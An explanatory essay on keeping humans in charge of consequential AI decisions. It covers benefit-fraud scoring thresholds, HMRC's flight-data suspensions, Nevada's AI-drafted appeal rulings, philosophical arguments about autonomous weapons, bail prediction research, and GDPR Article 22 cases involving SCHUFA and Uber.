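# Keeping People in Charge of Life-and-Death Decisions and Limiting Unfair Treatment by AI

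## How an AI output becomes a decision about a person

Governments, companies and armed forces use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, which patient a doctor sees first, whom the police stop and what a weapon strikes. Two rules for such systems recur in laws and ethical codes. An AI system should not decide alone when someone's life, liberty or livelihood is at stake, and it should not favour or harm people unfairly. Both rules concern consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, income, housing, education or access to services.

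This section covers both drone strikes and refused loans because the person affected can do little about a mistake in either case. Nobody can reverse a death. A family that loses its home after a benefit stops may win its appeal a year later and still not get the home back, and a job applicant whom a filter screens out may never learn that the filter existed. Since the people affected may be unable to undo the result, what happens before a state or company acts matters a great deal.

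### From data to action

Most of these systems follow the same steps. Data about a person goes into a model, the model produces a score, a threshold on that score sorts people into groups, and an action follows for each group.

In the UK, for example, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance to cover the time before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and some requests are fraudulent. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the system, a machine-learning model uses data from each claim as it arrives to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests which features of a claim tend to go with fraud. DWP staff then review claimants who score above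 the threshold, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

A staff member then reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. The reviewer does not see the score or know that the model referred the case. The DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so a referral alone does not mean the claimant is suspected. A claimant can appeal against a refusal or request the advance again.

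The DWP could check everyone before paying an advance, as it did when it required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, the department argues that returning to universal checks would be inefficient and would add steps for every honest claimant. It finds the model about three times better at picking out fraud than random selection, and says the typical delay for an honest person whom the model flags is one day.

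Several steps separate the score from the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Here, the model predicts, the threshold turns the prediction into a recommendation to review the case, an employee decides, and a payment system carries out the decision. An institution can assign a person to any of these steps, or to none.

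### Choosing which errors to accept

The data do not determine where to set the threshold for flagging a claim. Suppose a model screens 10,000 benefit claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and it catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It catches 160 frauds, misses 40, and flags 490 of the 9,800 honest claimants. About three in four of the 650 people flagged have done nothing wrong.

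The 490 are false positives (cases wrongly flagged) and the 40 are false negatives (cases wrongly missed). The model is good by most standards, since a random check of 650 claims would find about 13 frauds, while the 650 claims the model flags include 160. Most of the people it flags are still innocent, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to one, and even a small share of them is more people than the frauds it catches. The share of a group that has the trait in question is called the base rate, which is 2% here. If the base rate were 20%, 80% of the claimants flagged by the same model would be guilty.

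Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. The model gets 94.7% of the 10,000 claims right, but a model that never flagged anybody would get 98% right.

Raising the agency's threshold flags fewer people of both kinds, and lowering it flags more. The middle row below repeats the example above. The other two rows are also invented but show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
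|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 490 | 75% |
| Low | 190 | 10 | 1,470 | 89% |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 40 more frauds and flags 392 more honest people, about ten for each extra fraud. Going from the middle to the low one flags about 33 more honest people for each extra fraud. Whether either ratio is acceptable is a question about money, hardship and public trust. Somebody in the agency answers it whenever they set the threshold, even if they think of it as a technical setting. The totals also don't show whether the 490 come disproportionately from one group.

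A rough calculation suggests that the DWP's live model performs similarly. The department estimates fraud and error on advances at between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion. If about the same share of requests is fraudulent, a model three times better than chance would be right about fewer than one in four of the requests it flags.

### Stopping a payment or opening an inquiry

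The harm from wrongly flagging 490 honest households depends on what a flag does. If it opens an inquiry while payments continue, those households get a letter and some paperwork, staff examine 650 files, and 160 fraudsters collect a little longer. If it stops payment, the 490 households lose income until they prove their case.

In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, ran a small pilot that matched claimants against Home Office flight data to find people who had moved abroad. The pilot used data matching rather than an AI model, but a match served the same purpose as a high score from one. In a larger rollout that began in August 2025, HMRC suspended the payments of 23,794 claimants as it opened each inquiry and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*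 (2026) reports that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of them (about 14,000 people) as eligible and 38% as ineligible.

The data recorded only intended trips by air, so a cancelled holiday or a return by ferry could look like emigration. The news site The Detail reported that the data showed one mother taking a flight she had never checked in for; she was in hospital with sepsis at the time. The pilot had gone better, partly because experienced staff first looked for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. HMRC had to use temporary staff for the rollout, judged the employment check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

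The scheme was fairly effective at finding ineligible claims. HMRC estimates that this round saved £60 million, and the 38% hit rate is high compared with the worked example. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it kept the flight data, restored the early check, and gave claimants a month to respond before changing their payments.

Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child, or about £108 over four weeks. Across the 10,000 claims, giving four weeks' notice before suspending payments would send about £17,000 to the 160 fraudsters, while suspending payments immediately would withhold about £53,000 from the 490 honest families. The two sums are not quite comparable, since the agency may never recover the first and would pay back the second. But the families would go without the money in the meantime, and some may need it for rent.

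The threshold should also depend on what a flag triggers. Let L be the loss from paying a fraudulent claim and C the harm from flagging an honest one. If the model's probabilities are accurate, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above C / (C + L). With L at the average advance of about £570, a false flag that does £20 of harm in staff time and annoyance means the agency should flag anything above roughly 3%. If a false flag means weeks without income, and that harm is valued at £300, the cut-off rises to about 34%. If a flag used to trigger an inquiry and now triggers a suspension, an agency that keeps the same threshold has therefore changed its policy, probably without noticing.

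### Where the person stands

Engineers and lawyers describe human control by the person's position relative to the system. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens, like the DWP employee who decides on a referred advance. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene. For example, a bank's fraud software blocks a suspicious card payment within seconds, and staff who monitor the blocks can release it. A human out of the loop takes no part once the system is running, as when a lender's website immediately refuses a loan application. One system can combine these arrangements. The DWP's reviewers are in the loop for referred requests, but unflagged requests can be approved automatically, so only approvals happen without a person.

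A person's place in the process is a weaker guide to who decides than it seems. In assistive use, a person weighs the AI's information or advice and decides. For example, a family doctor might enter a patient's age and blood pressure into a heart-risk calculator, then discuss with the patient whether tablets are worth taking. In decisive use, the AI's output settles the outcome, even if a person formally signs it. If hiring software ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking alone determines that the other 380 are rejected, even though the recruiter signs their letters.

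The Child Benefit case falls between the two. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making and that staff made each suspension by hand. But in the busiest week staff opened 5,240 inquiries, under a procedure that suspended payment as soon as an inquiry began. Although staff were involved, for most claimants the match still seems to have determined whether payments stopped.

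France's data protection law of January 1978 opens by declaring that computing must serve every citizen. Under its second article, in the final text printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that judges someone's conduct may not be based on an automated profile of that person, while an administrative or private decision may not be based solely on one. The third article lets people find out and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Later summaries tend to blur the distinction between courts and other bodies. For example, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the law as barring courts only from relying "solely" on automated processing, but the law does not apply that word to courts.

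The European Union took up the idea in a 1995 directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, carried it forward by restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, with safeguards such as the right to have a human step in. The UK has since loosened its own version, and from February 2026 it permits most such decisions if safeguards are in place. Whether these rules apply depends largely on the word "solely", so regulators and courts have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

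### When the output is a written ruling

The French legislators had profiles in mind, which include scores. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can instead read the whole file and write the decision. In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce such a tool for unemployment benefit appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A state referee still holds the hearing. The tool, which Google supplies, then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must sign the ruling before it takes effect.

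A scoring model produces a prediction, and the agency sets the threshold for acting on it. A language model instead recommends a decision and gives reasons. Officials have no threshold to raise or lower, so the balance between wrongful payments and wrongful refusals depends on the model's training and the wording of its instructions, which makes it much harder to see.

The wording of a question can affect a language model's answer about a person, whereas a fixed scoring formula returns the same number for the same file every time. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) tested how consistent a model is by giving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, one borrower's details and explicit rules for sorting borrowers into low, medium or high risk. The test repeated the question 100 times under different wordings and settings. The right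 answer was medium, but under one wording some replies began with the wrong class and corrected themselves further down. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026), four language models scored invented patients' risk of hospitalisation, and the scores shifted when the researchers added clinically irrelevant details. The study also warns that the factors a model cites as important may not be the ones that moved the score. That is a serious problem for a benefits appeal, because the claimant would be contesting the written reasons.

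Accuracy is also harder to measure, because a ruling can reach the right result with the wrong sum or the wrong law. Nevada's contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times in ten. In testing, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law, a fault the agency says it has fixed. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test on insurance claims, six language models got the decision to pay or refuse right 74–80% of the time, but got both the decision and the amount right only 48–73% of the time.

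People are inconsistent too, sometimes more than AI models. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), language models and physicians rated the same preventive-care options, and the typical standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, but a claimant also has reason to complain when the result depends on which referee hears the case.

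Nevada estimates that an appeal ruling takes from ten minutes to several hours without the tool. With it, the draft takes five minutes and the referee's review another 10 to 30, so the simplest appeals take no less time. The difficulty is with the hardest appeals, where the tool saves hours only if half an hour is enough to check a ruling that would have taken the referee several hours to write.

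## Reasons for leaving the final decision to a person, and the replies

Nevada could save its referees 10 to 30 minutes on each appeal by letting the tool's draft take effect unsigned. Philosophers and lawyers have given five main reasons for leaving the final decision to a person anyway. They developed most of these arguments about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro suggests that similar arguments apply when a state automates arrest, deportation, eviction or the denial of healthcare.

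### Who takes the blame

Makers and operators normally answer for what a machine does, because they can predict it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can predict, even in principle, how learning machines will behave, so blaming the maker or operator would be unfair. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is to blame.

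Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related case against autonomous weapons:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could control or predict.
3. Nobody controls or can predict the choices of a weapon that really picks its own targets.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them either.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

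Sparrow imagines an aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly, and its software has calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army about this risk, and a system that learns will act on more than its programming, much as grown children act on more than their upbringing. The officer who sent the aircraft did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer, and if its suffering mattered, sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to take the blame for them.

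Armies reply that an officer who uses the weapon accepts the risk, just as an officer who orders long-range shelling is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this is unfair to the officer once the weapon makes its own choices. But people are often responsible for agents they do not directly control. MacIntosh (2017) cites a soldier in battle, a police officer on patrol and a lawyer at a trial, and argues that using robots in these roles raises few new philosophical problems. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends such weapons by arguing that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly.

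The reply is stronger in a benefits office than on a battlefield. The agency in the earlier example cannot predict which honest claimants its model will flag, but it knows roughly how many. It chose the threshold that produces these errors, so it can fairly take responsibility for them and pay compensation. Nobody can imprison an agency, though, so a gap in responsibility remains when a wrong calls for punishment as well as compensation.

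Putting a person at the end of the process can fail to close the gap, as *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) shows. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the core. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, and the tank that operators relied on instead stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

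After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports likewise concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot had suddenly handed control to the pilots. Airbus knew about the sensor fault and had begun to fix it on other planes. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking down just before the crash and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

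Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians had no way of knowing. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents.

A Nevada referee who has half an hour to check a long ruling is closer to the pilots than to the technicians. The referee holds all the evidence and could, in theory, have caught the mistake. Asaro calls a human decision-maker necessary but not sufficient. The person also needs training, information, time to deliberate and real accountability, and someone who approves targets as they stream past on a screen may be no better than an automaton. The responsibility argument therefore supports meaningful human involvement but not a bare signature, which may make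 things worse by moving the blame from the agency to a clerk.

### Dignity and the right reasons

Several critics of autonomous weapons argue that a killing is legitimate only if someone has grasped what a human life is worth and decided that there is good enough reason to end that particular life. They conclude that because a machine can do neither, it should not be allowed to kill, even if it always picks lawful targets. The campaign group Human Rights Watch adds that such weapons reduce people to data points. Asaro extends the principle to courts and to any official decision about a person's human rights, and holds that no level of machine performance would justify replacing the human.

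*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses a related argument by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who compare autonomous weapons to a racist soldier. The soldier enlists for the chance to kill members of a hated group, but obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets. Most people would still object to an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose. Similarly, an autonomous weapon may hit the right targets but cannot do so for the right reasons.

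The three also argued that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules for a computer to follow. This objection is somewhat weaker for large language models, because they learn patterns from enormous amounts of human writing and nobody writes rules of judgment for them. The question is then how good their judgments are when people test them.

The main reply is that the people at risk may care more about the outcome than about the attacker's motives. A family living next to a military target has good reason to worry about whether the missile hits the right building, and much less reason to worry about the thoughts of whoever aimed it. If soldiers would kill four bystanders in a set of attacks and an autonomous weapon would kill two, keeping the soldiers means two more bystanders die for the sake of motives that the victims never learn about.

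It is also unclear that killing with ordinary weapons shows more respect. A gun crew that fires at map coordinates 30 kilometres away does not weigh the worth of each person it might kill. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why it matters whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. Sparrow's later article *Robots and respect* accepts that if the weapon is only the means by which officers kill, the idea that using it is disrespectful rests largely on convention, though Sparrow still thinks this is enough to justify a ban. A 2016 response, also titled *Robots and Respect*, calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

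However, counting deaths per attack leaves out the number of attacks. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons make killing more routine and erode the moral restraint of the people who use them. If a weapon had half the error rate but commanders used it three times as often, it would kill 50% more bystanders.

The dignity argument is harder to apply outside war. Few people feel degraded when a speed camera triggers a fine, but many more would probably object to software that chose a prison sentence, perhaps because a sentence judges the person's conduct as a whole while the camera only measures speed. The strictest rule in France's 1978 law made a similar distinction.

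### A judge who could stand trial

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), by the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, argues that in a democracy, people who decide a fellow citizen's fate should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror may one day be a defendant, and a judge lives under the laws he or she applies. Software never faces a trial, so on this view it should not deliver verdicts, even if its verdicts would be more accurate.

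In practical terms, Asaro describes due process as the right to appeal to another person's understanding when questioning a rule or whether it fits one's case. The mother who was in hospital with sepsis when flight data showed her leaving the country needed to explain this to someone who could see at once what had happened.

In practice the roles rarely reverse. A judge who sets bail at $1,000 could almost always pay it, and much of the harm from bail comes from being unable to pay. The argument fits juries better than salaried officials.

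In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to have a human decide their case. Huq considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, make the state treat each case individually, or spare society wider harms, and finds that none of these generally justifies it. Huq would usually prefer an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 25% of the people it gives a 25% chance of doing something go on to do it.

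A right to calibration would give the individual less than it seems. The fraud model in the earlier example could be perfectly calibrated even if three in four of the people it flagged were innocent. Calibration describes a group, and only someone with thousands of outcomes can check it. An innocent claimant wants somebody to look at their own case. But a person may not need to make the original decision, as long as someone with the power to change it hears an appeal soon enough.

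### One model, one mistake everywhere

Officials make mistakes too, but different officials tend to make different ones. Copies of one model make the same mistake in the same kind of case, often repeating it before anyone notices, and some of the results are permanent. On this argument, a person should check a consequential decision before it takes effect.

Shared mistakes can shut a good applicant out of every lender. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all buy the same model, all five will refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no lender would see anything wrong in its own figures. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, since they already share credit records.

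The speed of automated systems adds to the problem. Asaro gives the example of the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones index. Share prices recovered most of the loss that day. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists failures that cascade at machine speed among the military objections to such weapons, and those failures would kill people.

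The best reply is that uniform mistakes are easier to find and fix. An agency can test a model on 100,000 past cases before using it, which it cannot do with a new employee, and can correct every copy at once. In HMRC's travel-data scheme, one badly ordered procedure harmed thousands of families, but a single change then fixed it for everyone. A human check would have added little if the staff doing it saw only the same flight data.

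This reply assumes that someone eventually learns which decisions were wrong, but a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A correction also comes too late for anyone the mistake has killed. When decisions can be reversed and errors soon come to light, testing and a cautious rollout could probably do most of what a human check does. But a strike on a building cannot be reversed, and its errors do not soon come to light.

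### Refusing an order

A government needs people to carry out an unjust policy, and some of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. In 1968, during the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, the American pilot Hugh Thompson landed a helicopter between US troops and the villagers they were about to attack, and told his crew to fire on the troops if they attacked. Software does what its owner has set it to do, so a government that replaces its officials with software removes a check on its own conduct.

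The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) gives a peacetime version. An experienced nurse refuses a chief physician's order to medicate an unwilling patient, knowing the patient can do without the drug. Under this argument, it would matter if the nurse were a robot, because the hospital could reprogram it and every other robot of its kind overnight.

However, most people do not refuse. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. Refusal can also be unjust. In 2015, after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue them marriage licences that software would have issued.

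AI developers already train models to refuse some requests, but whoever controls a model can retrain it, and a single change then alters every decision it makes. A government that needs 5,000 officials to carry out a policy has to persuade, pay or frighten 5,000 people. If it needs only five engineers, those five may not include any of the few people who would have objected. So even a low rate of refusal among officials has some value, and a model's trained refusal could replace it only if the government giving the orders could not remove it.

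### What people get wrong

The evidence that people usually obey is also part of the case for automation. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that Arkin's standard is better conduct than the average soldier's. He bases the comparison mainly on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians, and only 47% of soldiers agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can wait for a clear sign of hostility because its loss would matter little. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a component that would block any action prohibited by the laws of war.

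Asaro doubts that anyone could program those laws. A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, whether someone is doing so depends on the likely harm, how directly the act causes it, and whether the act is meant to help one side against the other. Applying those tests to a man carrying a box towards a truck takes a good deal of interpretation. The survey also cannot establish that a particular weapon would do better than soldiers, because it shows only how badly some soldiers behaved. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that opponents have to outweigh strong moral reasons for developing the technology, which would be right if the weapons did prove more accurate.

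Civilian decisions are inconsistent as well. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another judge in the same building to 88%. Differences between the cases may explain some of that gap, but hardly most of it.

The most detailed evidence comes from bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. Using a dataset of 758,027 defendants, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict failure to appear from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race.

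Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because we know what released defendants did, but not what the jailed ones would have done. The researchers partly solved this problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Because the outcomes of the 90 are known, the researchers can let the model choose ten of them to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. When they made this comparison, the model's choices had better outcomes.

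In a simulation covering all defendants, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear, while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

The last result is stronger evidence than the simulation, because all those defendants went free and the court recorded what happened. The simulation estimates outcomes for jailed defendants from released defendants with similar files. Judges may have jailed some people for reasons missing from the file, such as what they said in court, and those people may be riskier than estimated. Judges may also care about things other than missed court dates, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or leave children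 alone. In addition, the model never made real decisions. These results also don't show what judges do when they can see a score, which would take experiments on reviewers to find out.

Even if the true gain is half the simulated one, courts that used the better predictor would jail a fifth fewer people before trial, and many people would keep jobs and homes they would otherwise lose.

### Which objections better AI would remove

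Purves, Jenkins and Strawser complain that most objections to autonomous weapons are contingent, meaning they depend on shortcomings that better technology could remove. A principled objection would apply even to a flawless machine. Asaro draws the same distinction by separating whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from whether it ought to make them.

One way to sort the five arguments is to imagine a system that makes half as many mistakes as the best officials:

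| Argument | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|
| Reliability and scale | Weakens, though shared and irreversible errors still count for more than scattered ones |
| Responsibility | Applies to fewer cases, but is just as strong in each |
| Dignity and right reasons | Unchanged |
| A judge who could stand trial | Unchanged |
| The official who can refuse | Grows stronger, because governments would replace more officials |

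An argument from principle isn't necessarily decisive. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough reduction in wrongful deaths could outweigh their objection. Asaro rejects that trade-off, at least where human rights are at stake. The bail study gives a rough estimate of the harm this refusal can do. If its simulation is right, about two in five of the people judges keep in jail could be released at no extra risk. Anyone who defends human judgment on principle should be willing to explain that to those detainees.

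Most of that loss may be avoidable. The dignity argument, the role-reversal argument and the argument from refusal all concern harm that the state does to the person whose case it is deciding, so they give little reason to make a defendant wait for a judge before going home, or a claimant wait for an official before receiving money. A court could let software release people and require a judge to detain them, much as the DWP can approve unflagged advances automatically but leaves refusals to staff. The reliability and responsibility arguments still apply to automatic release, because a defendant wrongly released may hurt someone. For that risk, the accuracy of the decision matters most, and there is a good case that the model is the safer choice.

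Pope Leo XIV (2026) also takes the principled view. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October, he said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight. He warned that adding someone to a list of suspects or a border-control database risks reducing the person to a piece of data, and urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He also opposes legal personhood for AI systems, partly because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to deal with a faceless entity.

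Leo's list covers bail but not loans, jobs or benefits, unless losing them threatens someone's life. It also leaves open how much the person must do. A commander who has 20 seconds to cancel a strike and a judge who signs 60 detention orders in a morning both have some oversight, but it would be hard to call either informed.

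## When advice counts as a decision

Several legislatures have tried to define how much a person must do before the law treats a decision as human. The key word in the EU's test is "solely". The UK now uses "meaningful", California "replace" and Colorado "materially influences". The wording can affect whether a company is fined. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that software alone had cut drivers off from their work.

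### The EU's three conditions

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, applies only to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company ends a contract. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

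The EU's data protection authorities issued joint guidelines on the word "solely" in 2017. Rijo notes that the European Data Protection Board, where those authorities now coordinate, endorsed them in May 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". If staff routinely pass on an automated result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data.

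This test gives different results for two of the British benefit systems described earlier. The DWP employee who reviews a referred advance never sees the model's score, so the refusal can hardly rest on it. The score does determine who waits for a review, but the typical delay of one day is probably too short to count. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions are harder to defend. They began when the UK still had its own copy of Article 22, and the staff who made them had little to go on except the flight match. Under the guidelines, the suspensions could still count as automated decisions even though a person made each one by hand.

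Article 22's exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent are limited. Automation must be necessary for the contract, and an authorising law must protect the person's rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A stricter rule covers decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

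The contract exception is narrow under the guidelines' strict interpretation of "necessary". Automation does not count as necessary if an organisation could reach the same goal by a method that intrudes less on people's privacy.

### The credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 seems to assume that one organisation both runs the software and makes the decision. But in Germany, a private company called SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this credit score to banks, which decide whether to lend.

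A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method broadly, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

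The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) went against SCHUFA, holding that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score to decide whether to make a contract, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The calculation therefore affects the applicant significantly before anyone at the bank reviews the application.

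The judges also closed a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to anyone. The bank might have to explain the score but could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it. The applicant could then not get an explanation from either company.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although the article speaks of a "right". The company therefore breaks the law by making the decision, whether or not the person objects, which matters to people who never learn that software rejected them. SCHUFA's scoring needed one of the three exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law that might have supplied one, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

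The CJEU gave no figure for "strongly", and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a legal commentary, raises the question of what the word means in practice. A high refusal rate for low scorers does not by itself show that a bank relies strongly on the score. The bank might refuse 95% of them because its staff read the files and found low incomes and large debts, which also produce low scores. A better check would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, whose finances should be nearly the same. If the bank refuses 95% of those just below it and 10% of those just above, the score is deciding the outcome. Refusal rates of 55% and 50% would mean that the staff are weighing other things.

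Oddly, under this approach the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and advice when another does, so whether a credit agency complies with Article 22 depends on how its customers use its scores. An agency that cannot monitor them would be wise to assume that its scores count as decisions.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In the Uber case, the software's output affected the driver directly, with no clerk or bank in between. A driver whose account Uber deactivates cannot accept trips or earn money through the app until the account reopens.

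The case began in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed a collective complaint on behalf of 171 drivers with the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to the regulator's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

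Butler (2021), in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*, reported that the Amsterdam district court had ordered Uber to take back five British drivers and one Dutch driver. The drivers said that Uber's technology had wrongly marked them as fraudsters and that the company never gave them proper evidence. In a related case in 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal found that human involvement in Uber's removal of several drivers was little more than symbolic.

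The AP's decision covers deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP found that:

- Uber's systems automatically and temporarily deactivated drivers whom they suspected of fraud or whose customer reviews were too low.
- If the low reviews persisted, the deactivation became permanent, again automatically.
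- Uber did not tell drivers enough about these automated decisions.

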